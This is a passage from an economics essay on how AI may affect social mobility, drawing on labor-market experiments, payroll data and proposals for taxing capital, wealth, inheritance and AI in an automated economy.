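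This is a correlation, and no lottery or outside event decided which provinces bought chips. Provinces that import many chips probably also have more technology firms, more expensive housing and better universities, any of which could help the children of the rich. Age could also matter, because people born after 1980 were mostly in their twenties and thirties during the survey, ages at which the link between parents' and children's incomes tends to tighten, and chip imports were probably rising over the same years. The data also end before most workplaces had AI that could write or program, so they offer little evidence about AI that replaces office workers.

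### Norway's oil boom

If machines that reduce demand for poor families' labor also reduce their children's mobility, a rise in demand should increase it. Norway's discovery of oil in 1969 allows a test because it created a new industry in only some regions. Bütikofer, Dalla-Zuanna and Salvanes (2025), in *Breaking the Links*, found that the boom raised mobility among the men it directly affected, mostly because more sons of poor fathers moved up. Preexisting differences between regions don't explain the result.

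Education doesn't explain the rise in mobility either. A companion study by the same economists, which Urban (2025) summarizes in *Publication in the Journal of Environmental Economics and Management*, found that the boom made young people more likely to drop out of high school and less likely to go to university, except to study engineering. They did so mainly for financial reasons. Bütikofer and colleagues think the best explanation for the rise in mobility is a change in the relative pay of workers with different skills. Poor men's sons moved up because employers would pay more for work they could already do. This happened well before the state's oil fund grew large enough to matter to most families.

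Women's mobility did not rise, presumably because most of the new jobs went to men. Higher national income therefore wasn't enough to help daughters of poor families overtake daughters of richer ones without demand for their labor.

In an earlier version of the research, Bütikofer and Dalla-Zuanna also reported that the differences in mobility between regions did not last into the third generation. This fits the finding by Stuhler and a co-author that shifts in the relative pay of skills raise mobility only at first. AI could cause a similar temporary rise in mobility if it cut the pay of lawyers and programmers before that of electricians, since many electricians' children would then overtake the children of lawyers.

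## Trials and early data on AI in work and education

In Norway's oil regions, poor men's sons moved up because employers began to pay more for work the sons could already do. AI might instead help poor children by letting them do work that used to take years of training. Rich parents can more easily pay for that training, but their children's advantage shrinks if someone with a high-school diploma and an AI assistant can do a graduate's work.

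### Experiments in which weaker workers gain most

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant. The assistant, trained on millions of past conversations, including those of the best agents, suggested what to ask customers and how to explain the answer. Agents solved 15% more problems an hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents gained 30% or more, while the most experienced gained little. Leigh (2026) notes in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* that agents two months into the job did about as well with the assistant as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience.

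If a novice solves two problems an hour and a veteran solves three, the veteran is 50% more productive. If AI raises the novice's output by 30% and leaves the veteran's unchanged, the veteran's lead falls to about 15%.

All these agents already had the same job, so the study can't show whether AI helps people whom employers would normally turn away. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45. The less educated group had a high-school diploma and had completed less than half of any further course. Each participant received an email from a fictional boss about a struggling business, such as a cafeteria, and had to find the cause in a short report and propose a solution. A random half could use an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the best answers earned about $18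 in supermarket gift cards.

Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in that group did better than about 71% of the less educated group. With AI, the gap was 0.14 standard deviations, about three quarters smaller. Both groups improved, the less educated by 1.24 standard deviations and the more educated by 0.83. The remaining gap was partly because the more educated group gave the assistant more detailed instructions. About 13% of the people without the assistant probably used some other AI against the rules, so the true effect of AI may be a little larger.

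Cruces and colleagues then took the assistant away and asked everyone about the problem they had worked on. Less educated people who had used AI scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't, but still 0.20 below more educated AI users. The questions came immediately after the task, so they measure how well people understood that problem, not whether AI had made them better at solving others.

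### Experiments in which stronger workers gain most

Cruces and colleagues also review research that found the opposite. When Kenyan entrepreneurs got an AI business adviser, their revenues and profits did not change on average, because those who had been doing well gained and those who had been doing badly lost. Among more than 160,000 software developers, only the experienced ones clearly became more productive with AI. In a university debating competition, AI helped the stronger debaters more.

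The difference may depend on whether the assistant can supply a usable answer or only advice. A support agent can pass on a suggested reply, and the next customer's problem probably resembles one in the assistant's training data. A shopkeeper has to decide which of ten suggestions suits her shop, and a bad choice costs her money.

People in lower-paid jobs may also have less use for AI. *AI's impact on income inequality in the US* (Manning, 2024) points out that most of the early experiments compared workers within one fairly well-paid occupation. Manning and his colleagues had earlier estimated that the American jobs in which AI could speed up the most tasks were concentrated around $90,000 a year and above. If AI makes a junior lawyer 30% more productive, a senior lawyer 10% and a cleaner not at all, the gap between the two lawyers narrows, but both pull further ahead of the cleaner.

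Lombardi (2026), one of the economists who ran the Argentine experiment, warns in *AI can equalize not eliminate fundamental abilities* that more educated workers also use AI more. Lombardi adds that the companies now requiring staff to use AI are mostly technology firms with highly skilled employees. Almost everyone in the experiment had a computer, a tutorial and a reason to try the assistant, which many workers lack.

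### Who gets paid for the gain

Even where AI helps weaker workers most, their pay may not catch up. A skill pays well partly because few people have it. Suppose a lawyer charges $200 to review a contract, and an AI assistant then lets any clerk do it equally well in an hour. If clerks earn $25 an hour and the AI costs $5 to run, the review now costs $30 to produce.

| | Customer pays | Person doing the review gets | AI's owner gets |
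|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer without AI | $200 | $200 | nothing |
| Clerk with AI, many competing AI sellers | $30 | $25 | $5 |
| Clerk with AI, a single AI seller | just under $200 | $25 | almost $175 |

The clerk can now do a lawyer's work but still earns a clerk's wage, because employers can hire any number of other clerks. Customers get the gain if AI sellers compete, but the owners get it if one company controls the only good assistant. Leigh worries about the second case, in which a few AI providers become "toll roads" across the economy. Clerks' pay would rise only if cheap reviews increased demand so much that clerks became scarce.

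Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, calculate how this might work across the whole American labor market. They use workers' careers to estimate how different skills affect pay, then model AI taking over some tasks, speeding up others, and making others easier for people with less skill. They call this last effect simplification. In their scenario of moderate AI progress, average wages rise by 28%, and the ratio of pay at the 90th percentile to pay at the 10th falls by 24%. Simplification accounts for most of the narrowing. The occupations that gain the most workers are often those whose relative pay falls most, as in the clerk's case.

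The gains depend heavily on who uses AI. When Althoff and Reichardt include the costs of learning to use it, which are highest for less skilled workers, the pay ratio still falls by 15%, but average wages rise by only 0.3%.

Lower pay for skill should weaken the link between parents' and children's earnings, because rich parents then get less for the money they spend on schooling. In Solon's formula, if the return to skill fell by a quarter, the intergenerational elasticity of earnings would fall from 0.43 to 0.32 in the next generation, then settle at 0.37.

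But smaller pay gaps also mean that wealth accounts for more of the inequality between families, as in the earlier calculation prompted by the International Monetary Fund's model. Suppose the persistence of earnings falls from 0.4 to 0.35 and the spread of earnings shrinks by a quarter, while capital's share of income stays at 0.3. The persistence of total income then rises from 0.56 to 0.59 if wealth persistence is 0.8, but falls from 0.40 to 0.38 if wealth persistence is 0.4, which is close to what researchers measure for most families. So even the most encouraging experiments imply little change in overall mobility unless AI also changes who owns capital or how reliably they pass it on.

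### From assistant to replacement

In these trials, people kept the job and researchers measured how well they did it with AI help. Employers also care how much a person adds to what the AI could do alone. In the Argentine experiment, people who relied heavily on the assistant wrote good replies even with little effort. This helped the less educated group catch up, but it also gives employers a reason to give the task directly to the AI.

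Manning expected that as AI improves, customer support agents would go from answering questions to supervising the few cases that AI can't handle, and companies would need fewer of them. The least experienced agents, who gain most from an AI assistant, would probably lose their jobs first. He cited the Swedish payments company Klarna, which laid off 700 employees and about a year later reported that its AI did the work of 700 agents.

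A trial of an AI assistant can't show how an employer's hiring plans will change. Early results would look much the same whether or not AI later replaced the workers, just as the early results of Korinek and Suh's simulations look much the same under different elasticities of substitution. The experiments also tested weaker systems than companies can buy now. The Argentine participants typed questions to a chatbot in late 2025, whereas a year later AI agents often finish a day's software work on their own.

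Pay, prices and the number of jobs, which determine whether a child from a poor family gets hired, also stay the same during a short experiment. Payroll records track them over time, but the results are harder to interpret than an experiment's because there is no random assignment.

### The missing first jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use records from the American payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They rank occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other occupations, compared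 with 15% lower a year earlier. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and overall employment grew.

Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had. The drop was largest where people use AI to do a task for them. Where they use it mainly to improve their own work, employment held steady or grew. Base pay hardly changed, so the narrower performance gaps found in Argentina had not yet led to relatively higher pay for beginners.

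Something other than AI could explain much of this. Exposed and unexposed jobs were already following different trends around the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find an 18-point gap in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, but the gap falls to 9 points when they compare occupations with similar shares of graduates. That drop could mean that demand for new graduates fell for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI is good at what people learn from textbooks, so comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates may also remove some of AI's own effect. Leigh cites researchers who blame remote work, which makes beginners harder to train, but adjusting for it only narrows the 18-point gap to 15 points.

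Public American data point the same way but don't settle the cause. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) find that employment of the youngest workers in exposed jobs fell relative to other ages and jobs, by about 16% in one dataset and 12% in another. The second figure becomes much smaller and less certain when they calculate it differently. They also find similar relative declines during and after earlier recessions, before generative AI existed.

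In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark, in eleven occupations exposed to AI, about AI use at their workplaces and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Early-career jobs declined in several of these occupations, as in the United States, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots. They estimate that AI adoption could explain at most about a quarter of the decline. Two years after ChatGPT came out, chatbots had changed users' average earnings by less than 2%.

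Humlum and Vestergaard did find one sign of upward movement. Chatbot users were more likely to change occupation, and those who did moved into better-paid ones. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. Some of that gap comes from changing jobs, because the comparison is with workers in general rather than with other people who switched.

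Those records end in December 2024. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) uses later Danish data and finds a more worrying result. It compares firms that began using AI in 2023 with firms that didn't use it, measuring how far each departed from its own earlier growth. Adopters had fallen 6% behind after two years and 11% behind by late 2025. They hired less, especially for exposed jobs, and the drop was sharper among young graduates. Only adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff fell behind, and total Danish employment barely moved.

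The later data probably explain only part of the disagreement, because the 6% gap had opened within two years. Bonin and colleagues also asked different firms a different question, and their result comes entirely from small firms. The researchers don't claim that AI caused the slowdown, since firms that decide to grow without hiring may adopt AI as part of the same plan. Even so, it is no longer accurate to cite Denmark as a country where employers who use AI hire as before.

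Young workers in Australia seem less affected so far. *AI and employment in Australia* (2026), a report by the government's employment department, DEWR, finds that employment has grown slightly faster among people aged 20 to 24 than among those over 25 since ChatGPT came out. A rising share of young graduates work in jobs that need a degree. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 5.6% up to February 2026, compared with 9.5% in the least exposed fifth. But much of the exposed work is clerical, which was already shrinking, and the link between exposure and slower growth disappears under some other measures of exposure.

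Payroll totals are a poor guide to AI's effect on jobs at this stage. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) finds no decline by early 2026 in total American payroll, or in exposed industries compared with others, but notes that the data would look the same whether AI was spreading slowly or having no effect. If AI is going to replace people, the effect should appear first in the hiring of beginners, which has fallen in both the American and the newer Danish figures.

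The effect on social mobility depends on whose children don't get hired, and these estimates don't separate young workers by their parents' income. If firms hire fewer beginners but still choose the best applicants, rich and poor children both lose some of their chances, but if firms fill the remaining places through contacts, the children of people already in the profession keep theirs. Lombardi argues that less educated people usually get started in entry-level jobs, so AI might close the performance gap while removing the jobs in which they could have used AI.

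### What beginners learn from experts

In a first job, beginners also learn unwritten skills, such as how to tell that a client is hiding something, by working next to someone who has them. It's hard to write a contract for this teaching because nobody can check how much the expert passed on, so employers provide it mostly as a by-product of needing junior staff.

Automating junior work can slow the spread of skills even if the number of junior jobs stays the same. Suppose the best lawyer in a city needs four assistants to draft documents, and each learns her methods. AI then does most of the drafting, so she keeps one assistant and the other three find junior jobs with average lawyers. The city produces more legal work this year with as many juniors as before, but ten years later it has one lawyer she trained instead of four. If AI let her supervise eight assistants, her methods would spread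 faster.

The customer-support trial is a hopeful example, because the AI assistant passed on the best agents' answers to people who might never have worked beside them. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, by contrast, people build skills by doing tasks slightly beyond their ability, so average skill falls when AI makes tasks easier.

If employers train fewer beginners, children of professionals would probably lose least. A surgeon or a company owner can teach her own son on evenings and weekends or take him into the firm, and that kind of teaching becomes more valuable as employers do less of it.

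### AI tutors

Schools could replace some of the teaching that employers stop providing, and AI tutors could make that teaching cheap. How much students learn from an AI tutor probably depends on how hard they work with it.

Cruces and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which people who relied on AI instead of making an effort did worse when they later worked without it. In Cruces and colleagues' own experiment, heavy AI users did much better afterwards only if they had worked hard at the task.

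An AI tutor that raised every child's skills equally would raise living standards without changing any family's relative position. To increase relative mobility, it would have to help poor children more than rich ones, which is unlikely if the children who work hardest with it are those whose parents have time to sit with them. A cheap tutor might do more to narrow gaps between countries than within them, since it would probably help most where good teachers are scarce.

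### How long schooling keeps paying

Mass schooling raised mobility in the United States because employers paid for what it taught. So better teaching can raise mobility now only as long as employers keep paying for what students learn.

A child who starts school at 5 in 2026 turns 22 in 2043. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected workers to receive 45% of income in 2050 even under rapid AI progress. If they are right, her education will still raise her earnings for much of her career, and governments that want more mobility have good reason to fund poor children's schooling now. If machines can do all work within five years, as in Korinek and Suh's fastest scenario, she will never earn much from what she learned.

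Which skills people learn would matter too. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, verbal skills lose the most value, while math and manual skills keep more of theirs. Degrees in engineering and architecture become more valuable, and degrees in law, political science and philosophy less so. Teaching adults to use AI may help as much as changing which skills or degrees people pursue, because the cost of learning to use it nearly cancelled out the average wage gain in the model.

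In *AI and Human Capital Accumulation*, Lu and Ma (2026) model how households change their training and saving when they expect AI to advance. They assume AI shrinks the extra pay for mid-level skills and raises it for top expertise. In the model, some mid-skilled people then train for the top level, while others stop investing in skills and move down. Output grows more than it would if nobody adjusted, but income and spending become more unequal.

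In Lu and Ma's model, families in the middle save more because their pay has become riskier, which limits the rise in wealth inequality. This saving might be the most useful response for mobility, because savings would still bring in money after skills stopped doing so. But when Lu and Ma assume that AI also raises the requirements for top jobs, families already at the top do most of the extra training and saving, and wealth inequality grows further.

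These results depend on Lu and Ma's assumptions about how AI affects pay. Althoff and Reichardt find that AI lowers the return to skill, which would imply quite different results. Pay has changed too little in the American and Danish data to show which model is more accurate. A family deciding in 2026 whether to spend $100,000 on a degree or on shares can't rely on either model, and a family without $100,000 doesn't have that choice.

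Schooling would still matter if wages stopped mattering. People with more education may look after their health and vote with a better understanding of what governments are doing. The adoption studies suggest that children learn at home how to handle money. Schools could teach some of this to children whose parents never had money, although it would help them only if they had something to invest. Laine worries that a state that doesn't need skilled workers has less reason to pay for good schools. Rich parents could still buy their children an education, but other children would depend on voters being willing to pay for it.

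## Evidence on taxing capital, wealth and inheritance

If wages shrink, governments will need other sources of revenue to keep paying for poor children's schooling. They could tax wealth, capital income, inheritances, consumption or machines. Some of these taxes could change which families are rich, while others would only raise living standards for the poor.

### What each tax would change

In the five-family example, one future narrowed the income gaps without any family changing place. Almost any tax can do that if the government shares out the proceeds. Slowing the concentration of ownership is harder because it requires large fortunes to grow more slowly than small ones. Weakening the family link requires owners' children to get less of their parents' property, or other children to get more property of their own. The table assumes that most income comes from capital and that the government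 pays out the proceeds equally in cash, except where noted.

| Tax on | Gaps in income after tax | Concentration of ownership | Link between parents' and children's wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns on capital | Narrows them | Slows it somewhat | Little effect |
| Wealth, every year | Narrows them | Slows it if larger fortunes pay higher rates | Weakens it if other children receive property |
| Inheritances and large gifts | Narrows them slowly | Slows it once a generation | Weakens it directly |
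| Spending | Narrows them | Little effect | Little effect |
| Land and natural resources | Narrows them slightly | Affects mainly landowners | Affects mainly landowning families |
| Compute and robots | Narrows them | Little effect at a flat rate | Little effect |
| Use of AI software | May narrow them for a while | Little effect | Little effect |

How the government uses the money can matter more than the tax. Suppose nobody has wages, and everyone earns the same return and spends the same fraction of their wealth. Each year the government takes 2% of every fortune and gives each person an equal share, which they keep invested. After 30 years, a family that began with ten times the average wealth has 5.9 times the average, and a family that began with nothing has about 45% of it. A single 45% tax on every estate, shared equally, would have about the same result. The families are still in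 their original order, but their fortunes are now close enough for luck, marriage or saving to move one past another.

If people spend their shares instead, every fortune shrinks by the same 2% a year, and the family that began with nothing still owns nothing. In their survey of policies for transformative AI, Growiec and colleagues similarly conclude that taxing capital, compute or robots to fund a basic income makes after-tax incomes more equal but leaves ownership unchanged. Among the policies they review, only universal basic capital changes ownership.

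With a capital share of 0.6 and wealth persistence of 0.8, the earlier formula gave a persistence of 0.76 for total income. Taxing capital income at 50% and wages at 10% would lower the persistence of after-tax income to 0.68. If the 2% wealth tax instead lowered wealth persistence to 0.44, and recipients kept their shares, the persistence of total income would fall to 0.43, close to that of earnings alone.

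### Why a capital tax would cost more growth after automation

Today, a tax on capital makes a country somewhat poorer but doesn't slow its growth for long. As investment falls, each remaining machine has more workers to run it and earns more, until investing is worthwhile again. In a textbook economy where capital gets a third of income, a 25% tax on returns eventually lowers output by about 13%. Growth then returns to the rate set by technological progress.

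Trammell and Patel point out that this recovery depends on machines needing workers. If machines can build and run more machines, growth comes from reinvesting what they earn. Suppose machines earn 20% a year and their owners reinvest four fifths of it, so the economy grows 16% a year. If the government taxes those earnings at 25% and spends the money on current needs, owners keep 15% and growth falls to 12%. After 20 years the economy is half the size it would otherwise have been, and the gap keeps widening. But it is still nearly ten times its original size, so voters might well accept the loss.

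A flat tax on spending doesn't reduce the reward for saving. Suppose someone can spend $100 now or invest it and spend $200 later. If the government takes a quarter of all spending, she can have $75 now or $150 later, so waiting still doubles what she can spend. If it takes a quarter of investment returns instead, she can have $100 now or $175 later, so she gains less by waiting.

A flat spending tax still lets ownership concentrate. Suppose two equally rich families earn 10% a year, and one spends 1% of its fortune each year while the other spends 4%. After 50 years the thrifty family is about four times as rich as the other, whatever share of their spending goes in tax. Trammell and Patel concede that the most patient families still end up owning everything in the long run. Everyone else might live well on the payouts, but their children would have no more chance of becoming owners than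 before.

That is why they favor capital taxes with rates that rise with wealth, despite the cost to growth. A progressive tax on spending would work much the same way if the government could commit to it, but otherwise the rich could put off spending until a government with lower rates took office. They also favor keeping ownership itself widespread, because it carries power. Without that aim, they say, the state might as well own all the capital and share the income equally.

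They think inheritance is especially good to tax, because people seem to care less about their heirs' spending than about their own. They cite research suggesting that about half of what people leave is money they would have spent had they lived longer. An inheritance tax should therefore discourage saving less than a tax paid during life. They suggest taxing large inheritances and topping up small ones, perhaps starting from a "baby bonus" for every child. The weakness is that the tax collects nothing until someone dies, and longer lives would delay the revenue further.

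Trammell and Patel also consider a rule that rich people must spend a minimum share of their wealth, as American law already requires of foundations. It would work like a 100% tax on saving above some level. They add that people with little wealth might need a maximum spending rate, to stop them from selling the assets their descendants would depend on.

### Taxing what can move and what can't

Investors can move capital abroad more easily than workers can move themselves, and fast growth would make it easier still. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries. One raises its tax, so she puts all her new investment in the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much of her capital as the high-tax one after about eight years at a 5% return, or seven months at a 100% return. Trammell and Patel add that machines that don't need workers can go almost anywhere, including international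 waters and space.

Governments can pressure tax havens today partly because havens are small. In 2010 the United States pushed Switzerland away from banking secrecy by threatening foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America. In an economy where capital alone drives growth, a haven that attracted enough machines might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel hope AI will make it easier to monitor and enforce treaties, but they call this hope tenuous.

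Land can't move, and taxing it doesn't reduce its supply. But if natural resources earn about 5% of world income, a tax on them could raise at most that 5%, because no one would want to own land that was taxed more than it earned. Urban land adds more, but its value depends on people needing to live near one another, and they would need to less if work disappeared.

How to tax AI depends on which part of it earns the money. A compute or robot tax is a tax on capital. *AI 2040: Plan A* (Larsen and co-authors), which Growiec and colleagues discuss, suggests auctioning permits to build robots and compute and paying the revenue out as a citizens' dividend. This charge would be harder to evade because companies would pay before they built anything.

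A "token tax" would instead charge for each token, the small unit of text by which AI companies bill customers. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) reports that the entrepreneur Mark Cuban suggested one in 2026 and that Dario Amodei has floated a 3% levy on revenue from AI models. Critics reply that companies define their own tokens and could count fewer of them. They also say prices have fallen about two-hundred-fold a year. At that pace, a per-token tax equal to half this year's price would be a hundred times next year's price.

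Growiec and colleagues expect a token tax to stop mattering in the long run, because software's share of income vanishes in their full-automation scenario. Wossnig instead assumes that the owners of the best models keep charging a large markup. Which of them is right depends mostly on competition between AI companies, most of which still lose money.

### Which taxes, and in what order

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, set out an order in which governments might switch from one tax to another. They start from today's usual advice, which is to tax wages and spending but not ordinary investment returns. As labor's share of income falls toward zero, so does the most a wage tax can raise. If wages are a tenth of national income, even a 60% tax on them raises only 6% of national income.

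Korinek and Lockwood would rely on consumption taxes in their first stage, when people do little of the work but still do all the consuming. A constant tax on spending has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-time levy on existing wealth, because a fortune buys less once every future purchase costs more. It would take the same share of every fortune a hereditary class held when the tax began, then leave those fortunes to grow as before. Taxes on tokens and robot services fit this stage if they apply only to final customers, like a sales tax. Korinek and Lockwood save taxes on the machines themselves for later because those would discourage investment.

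The later stage begins if AI systems use a growing share of resources for their own purposes, which a tax on human spending would miss. The paper compares taxing AI capital to managing a fishery, where taking too much now leaves less to catch later. In its simple version, the best yearly tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4%. If that capital grew by 20% a year, a 4% tax would still let it grow by about 15%, and yearly revenue would be 17 times as large after 20 years.

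Korinek and Lockwood favor taxing rents at every stage, meaning returns above what investors need to go ahead. If investors would build a data center for an 8% return and it earns 30%, the government can tax the other 22 points without stopping the project. But a high return may also be the reward for a risky bet. Someone who funds ten companies, nine of which fail, needs a very high return on the tenth. Still, the largest new fortunes come from rents, so taxing rents would affect founders more than ordinary savers.

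Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, ask what would happen to the American budget if tax law stayed as it is. In official projections, federal debt rises from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in three decades. They add four versions of the AI economy to those projections:

| Extra productivity growth a year | Who gets the extra income | Workers who lose jobs | Debt after 30 years, relative to the projection |
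|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion | None | 39 points lower |
| 0.5 points | Top fifth by income | None | 49 points lower |
| 0.5 points | Top fifth by income | 2% | 49 points lower |
| 1 point | Owners of capital in the top fifth | 6% | 49 points lower |

The economy in the last row grows much faster than the others, but its debt falls no further than in the two rows above because the extra income goes to capital, which the government taxes lightly. Dynan and colleagues put the tax rate on this income at about 15%, compared with the 25.9% that the top fifth pays on all its income. If the government taxed this income at 25.9%, debt would be 94 points lower.

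The rate is low partly because of a rule about inheritance. When someone dies owning shares that have risen in value, American law lets the heirs count gains only from the day of death. If a founder's shares were worth $1 million when she got them and $100 million when she died, heirs who sell the next day owe no income tax on the $99 million. The estate tax may still apply, but the income tax rule gives families a reason to hold appreciated shares until death. Ending this rule would be a modest reform by the standards of this debate, and it would act on the link between parents' wealth and their children's.

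### How rich people respond to the taxes they already face

Switzerland's cantons set their own wealth tax rates, so economists can compare cantons that change their rate with cantons that don't. Brülhart, Gruber and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes*, found that cutting the rate by one percentage point raised reported wealth by at least 43% after six years. About a quarter of the rise came from taxpayers moving, and a fifth from house prices. Extra saving explained little of the rest. The most likely explanation is that people had been hiding less visible assets, which they could do because Swiss banks don't report customers' holdings to the tax office.

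One percentage point sounds small, but for someone earning 5% on a fortune, a 1% tax on it takes a fifth of the income.

Denmark had one of the world's highest wealth taxes. It cut the tax sharply from 1989 and abolished it in 1997. *Wealth Taxation and Wealth Accumulation* (Jakobsen, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2020) found that fortunes grew faster after the cut, with a larger effect on the very wealthy than on the moderately wealthy. Few people leave a country because of a wealth tax, however. Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues estimated from Scandinavian records that each extra percentage point of wealth tax reduces the number of top wealth-holders by about 2%, according to Wossnig.

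Evasion, slower wealth growth and emigration all reduce tax revenue, but they affect mobility differently. If a family hides its fortune, the children inherit all of it and the tax fails completely. If the tax makes the fortune grow more slowly, as the Danish results suggest, the heirs receive less, even though the government collects less than it hoped. A family that emigrates keeps its money, and its old country looks more equal because the family has gone.

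Estate taxes also make some people move. Before 2001, a federal credit meant that very rich Americans owed the same estate tax wherever they lived. Moretti and Wilson (2023) found in *Taxing Billionaires* that after Congress phased out the credit, the number of Forbes 400 members living in states with their own estate taxes fell by 35% relative to other states. Most states would still gain revenue from an estate tax, because the tax collected when a billionaire dies exceeds the income tax lost from those who leave. A national tax would be harder to avoid than a state one, since moving from New York to Florida is much easier than giving up American citizenship.

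People also seem to put off planning for their heirs. *Bequest and Tax Planning* (Kopczuk 2007) found that among rich Americans, reported estates were 15% to 20% smaller for those who died after an illness of months or years than for those who died suddenly. Medical bills and lost income didn't explain the difference, so the sick had probably been giving away or rearranging their wealth. Most could have started years earlier. The delay supports Trammell and Patel's view that people prefer holding wealth themselves to passing it on, and suggests that an inheritance tax works best when death is unexpected.

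### A simulated economy with and without a wealth tax

No country has tried these taxes with AI doing most of the work. Wossnig, a computer scientist, simulates this case with 2,000 people over 600 periods, as the share of tasks that machines do rises from half to about 95%. In the model, some people persistently earn higher returns than others, so wealth concentrates, and machines and workers remain gross complements.

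With no tax at all, the Gini coefficient for wealth settles at 0.63. An income tax that funds a basic income lowers it only to 0.58, while a wealth tax lowers it to about 0.15. A 1% wealth tax is enough to bring it down to 0.19, and rates above 2% bring no further reduction. The income tax helps people spend more but gives them hardly any property, which fits the simpler arithmetic above.

Wossnig treats the size of the fall as an upper limit. In Wossnig's model, the government takes part of the tax as shares at book value, with no fall in their price and no difficulty selling them. It gradually becomes the majority owner of the economy, so much of the equality among households reflects the state's holdings. Wossnig also assumes that a 2% tax shrinks the wealth people declare by about 1.5%, whereas in Switzerland a one-point change in the tax rate moved declared wealth by tens of percent.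 The conclusion that avoidance makes little difference may therefore result from assuming such a small response.

For the question of a hereditary class, the model's larger limitation is that it leaves out inheritance. When a person dies, a newcomer with little wealth takes their place, as if the state confiscated nearly every estate. The Gini without taxes still reaches 0.63, so differences in returns alone can produce a very unequal society in which nobody is born rich.

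Wossnig then compares a country that owns its AI, like the United States, with one that imports it, like Britain. AI companies charge a markup worth about 13% of national output. In the importing country this leaves as a licence fee, which local firms deduct from their profits, so corporate tax hardly touches it. The foreign owners use the money to buy local companies:

| Policy in the importing country | Revenue, % of output | Wealth Gini | Foreign share of capital |
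|---|---|---|---|
| No special tax | 0 | 0.544 | 69% |
| 15% tax on robot income | 1.5 | 0.540 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 0.535 | 51% |
| 30% tax on licence fees, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 0.506 | 40% |

In the country that owns the AI, ownership stays at home, but wealth is more unequal than in the importing country, with a Gini of 0.60. A wealth tax works there because the owners are residents. The importing country can't tax the owners, and it looks more equal only because they live abroad.

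The markup is illustrative, and tax treaties usually cap charges on licence fees far below 30%. The 69% also depends on foreign owners spending all their income on British assets. They would own less if they spent some of it on British goods. Still, a whole country's children could plausibly inherit less than their parents did in this way, and a tax on domestic fortunes would not prevent it.

### Would voters pass such taxes, and would they last?

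The largest American test of a wealth tax so far was California's Proposition 40 in November 2026. It would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion, mostly to fund health care. Voters rejected it, with 52% against, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). Opponents spent $378 million, more than ten times as much as supporters, as Hwang (2026) reports in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*. The union behind the measure plans to try again in 2028.

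Voters also narrowly passed Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on financial assets. Billionaires had put it on the ballot to counter the wealth tax (Yu, Hwang and Kuang 2026, *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*). The legislature can't override it, so only another ballot measure can undo it.

Spending may not be the whole explanation, since Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, also opposed the tax, and opponents warned that billionaires would leave and the state would lose their income tax. The proposal would have had little lasting effect on family fortunes, because a fortune that earns 5% a year regains a one-time 5% loss in about a year.

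Taxes on high incomes did much better. ABC News reports that in the same year, voters in Washington upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, voters in Colorado adopted higher rates for high earners, and voters in California extended an existing tax on incomes above $371,000. Legislatures in Hawaii, Maine and Rhode Island passed similar taxes. American voters seem more willing to tax rich people's income than their wealth, even though the wealth is what their children inherit.

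Inheritance taxes are often unpopular too. In November 2025 more than three quarters of Swiss voters rejected a 50% tax on inheritances above 50 million francs. Some of the opposition comes from misunderstanding who pays. In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2015) found that telling Americans how few estates owe the estate tax roughly doubled support for it, but barely changed views on most other policies. An inheritance tax that everyone knew applied only to large fortunes might be more popular than past polls suggest, although the Swiss proposal applied only to large fortunes and still failed.

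Inequality alone has rarely been enough to get such taxes passed. Scheve and Stasavage (2016), in *Taxing the Rich*, compared top rates of income and inheritance tax in 20 countries over two centuries. Rates didn't reliably rise when inequality rose or when poorer people got the vote. They rose steeply when countries conscripted millions of people for the world wars, because politicians could argue that the rich should pay more while poorer families were sending their sons to fight. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, is more hopeful, listing the income tax, estate taxes and value-added taxes as responses, sometimes late, to major economic change.

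If Scheve and Stasavage are right, AI would make heavy taxes on the rich less likely in one way, because robot armies need no conscripts. A similar argument applies to work. Some economists hold that democracy spread because factories needed workers, who could organize and strike. Once production doesn't need them, their political power might fade along with their wages. Joseph Stiglitz worries that this is already starting. He warns in Gioino (2026), *Nobel laureate Joe Stiglitz says not only can AI take your job*, that economic inequality can turn into political inequality, and that technology leaders are pushing for a smaller government just when a larger one would be needed.

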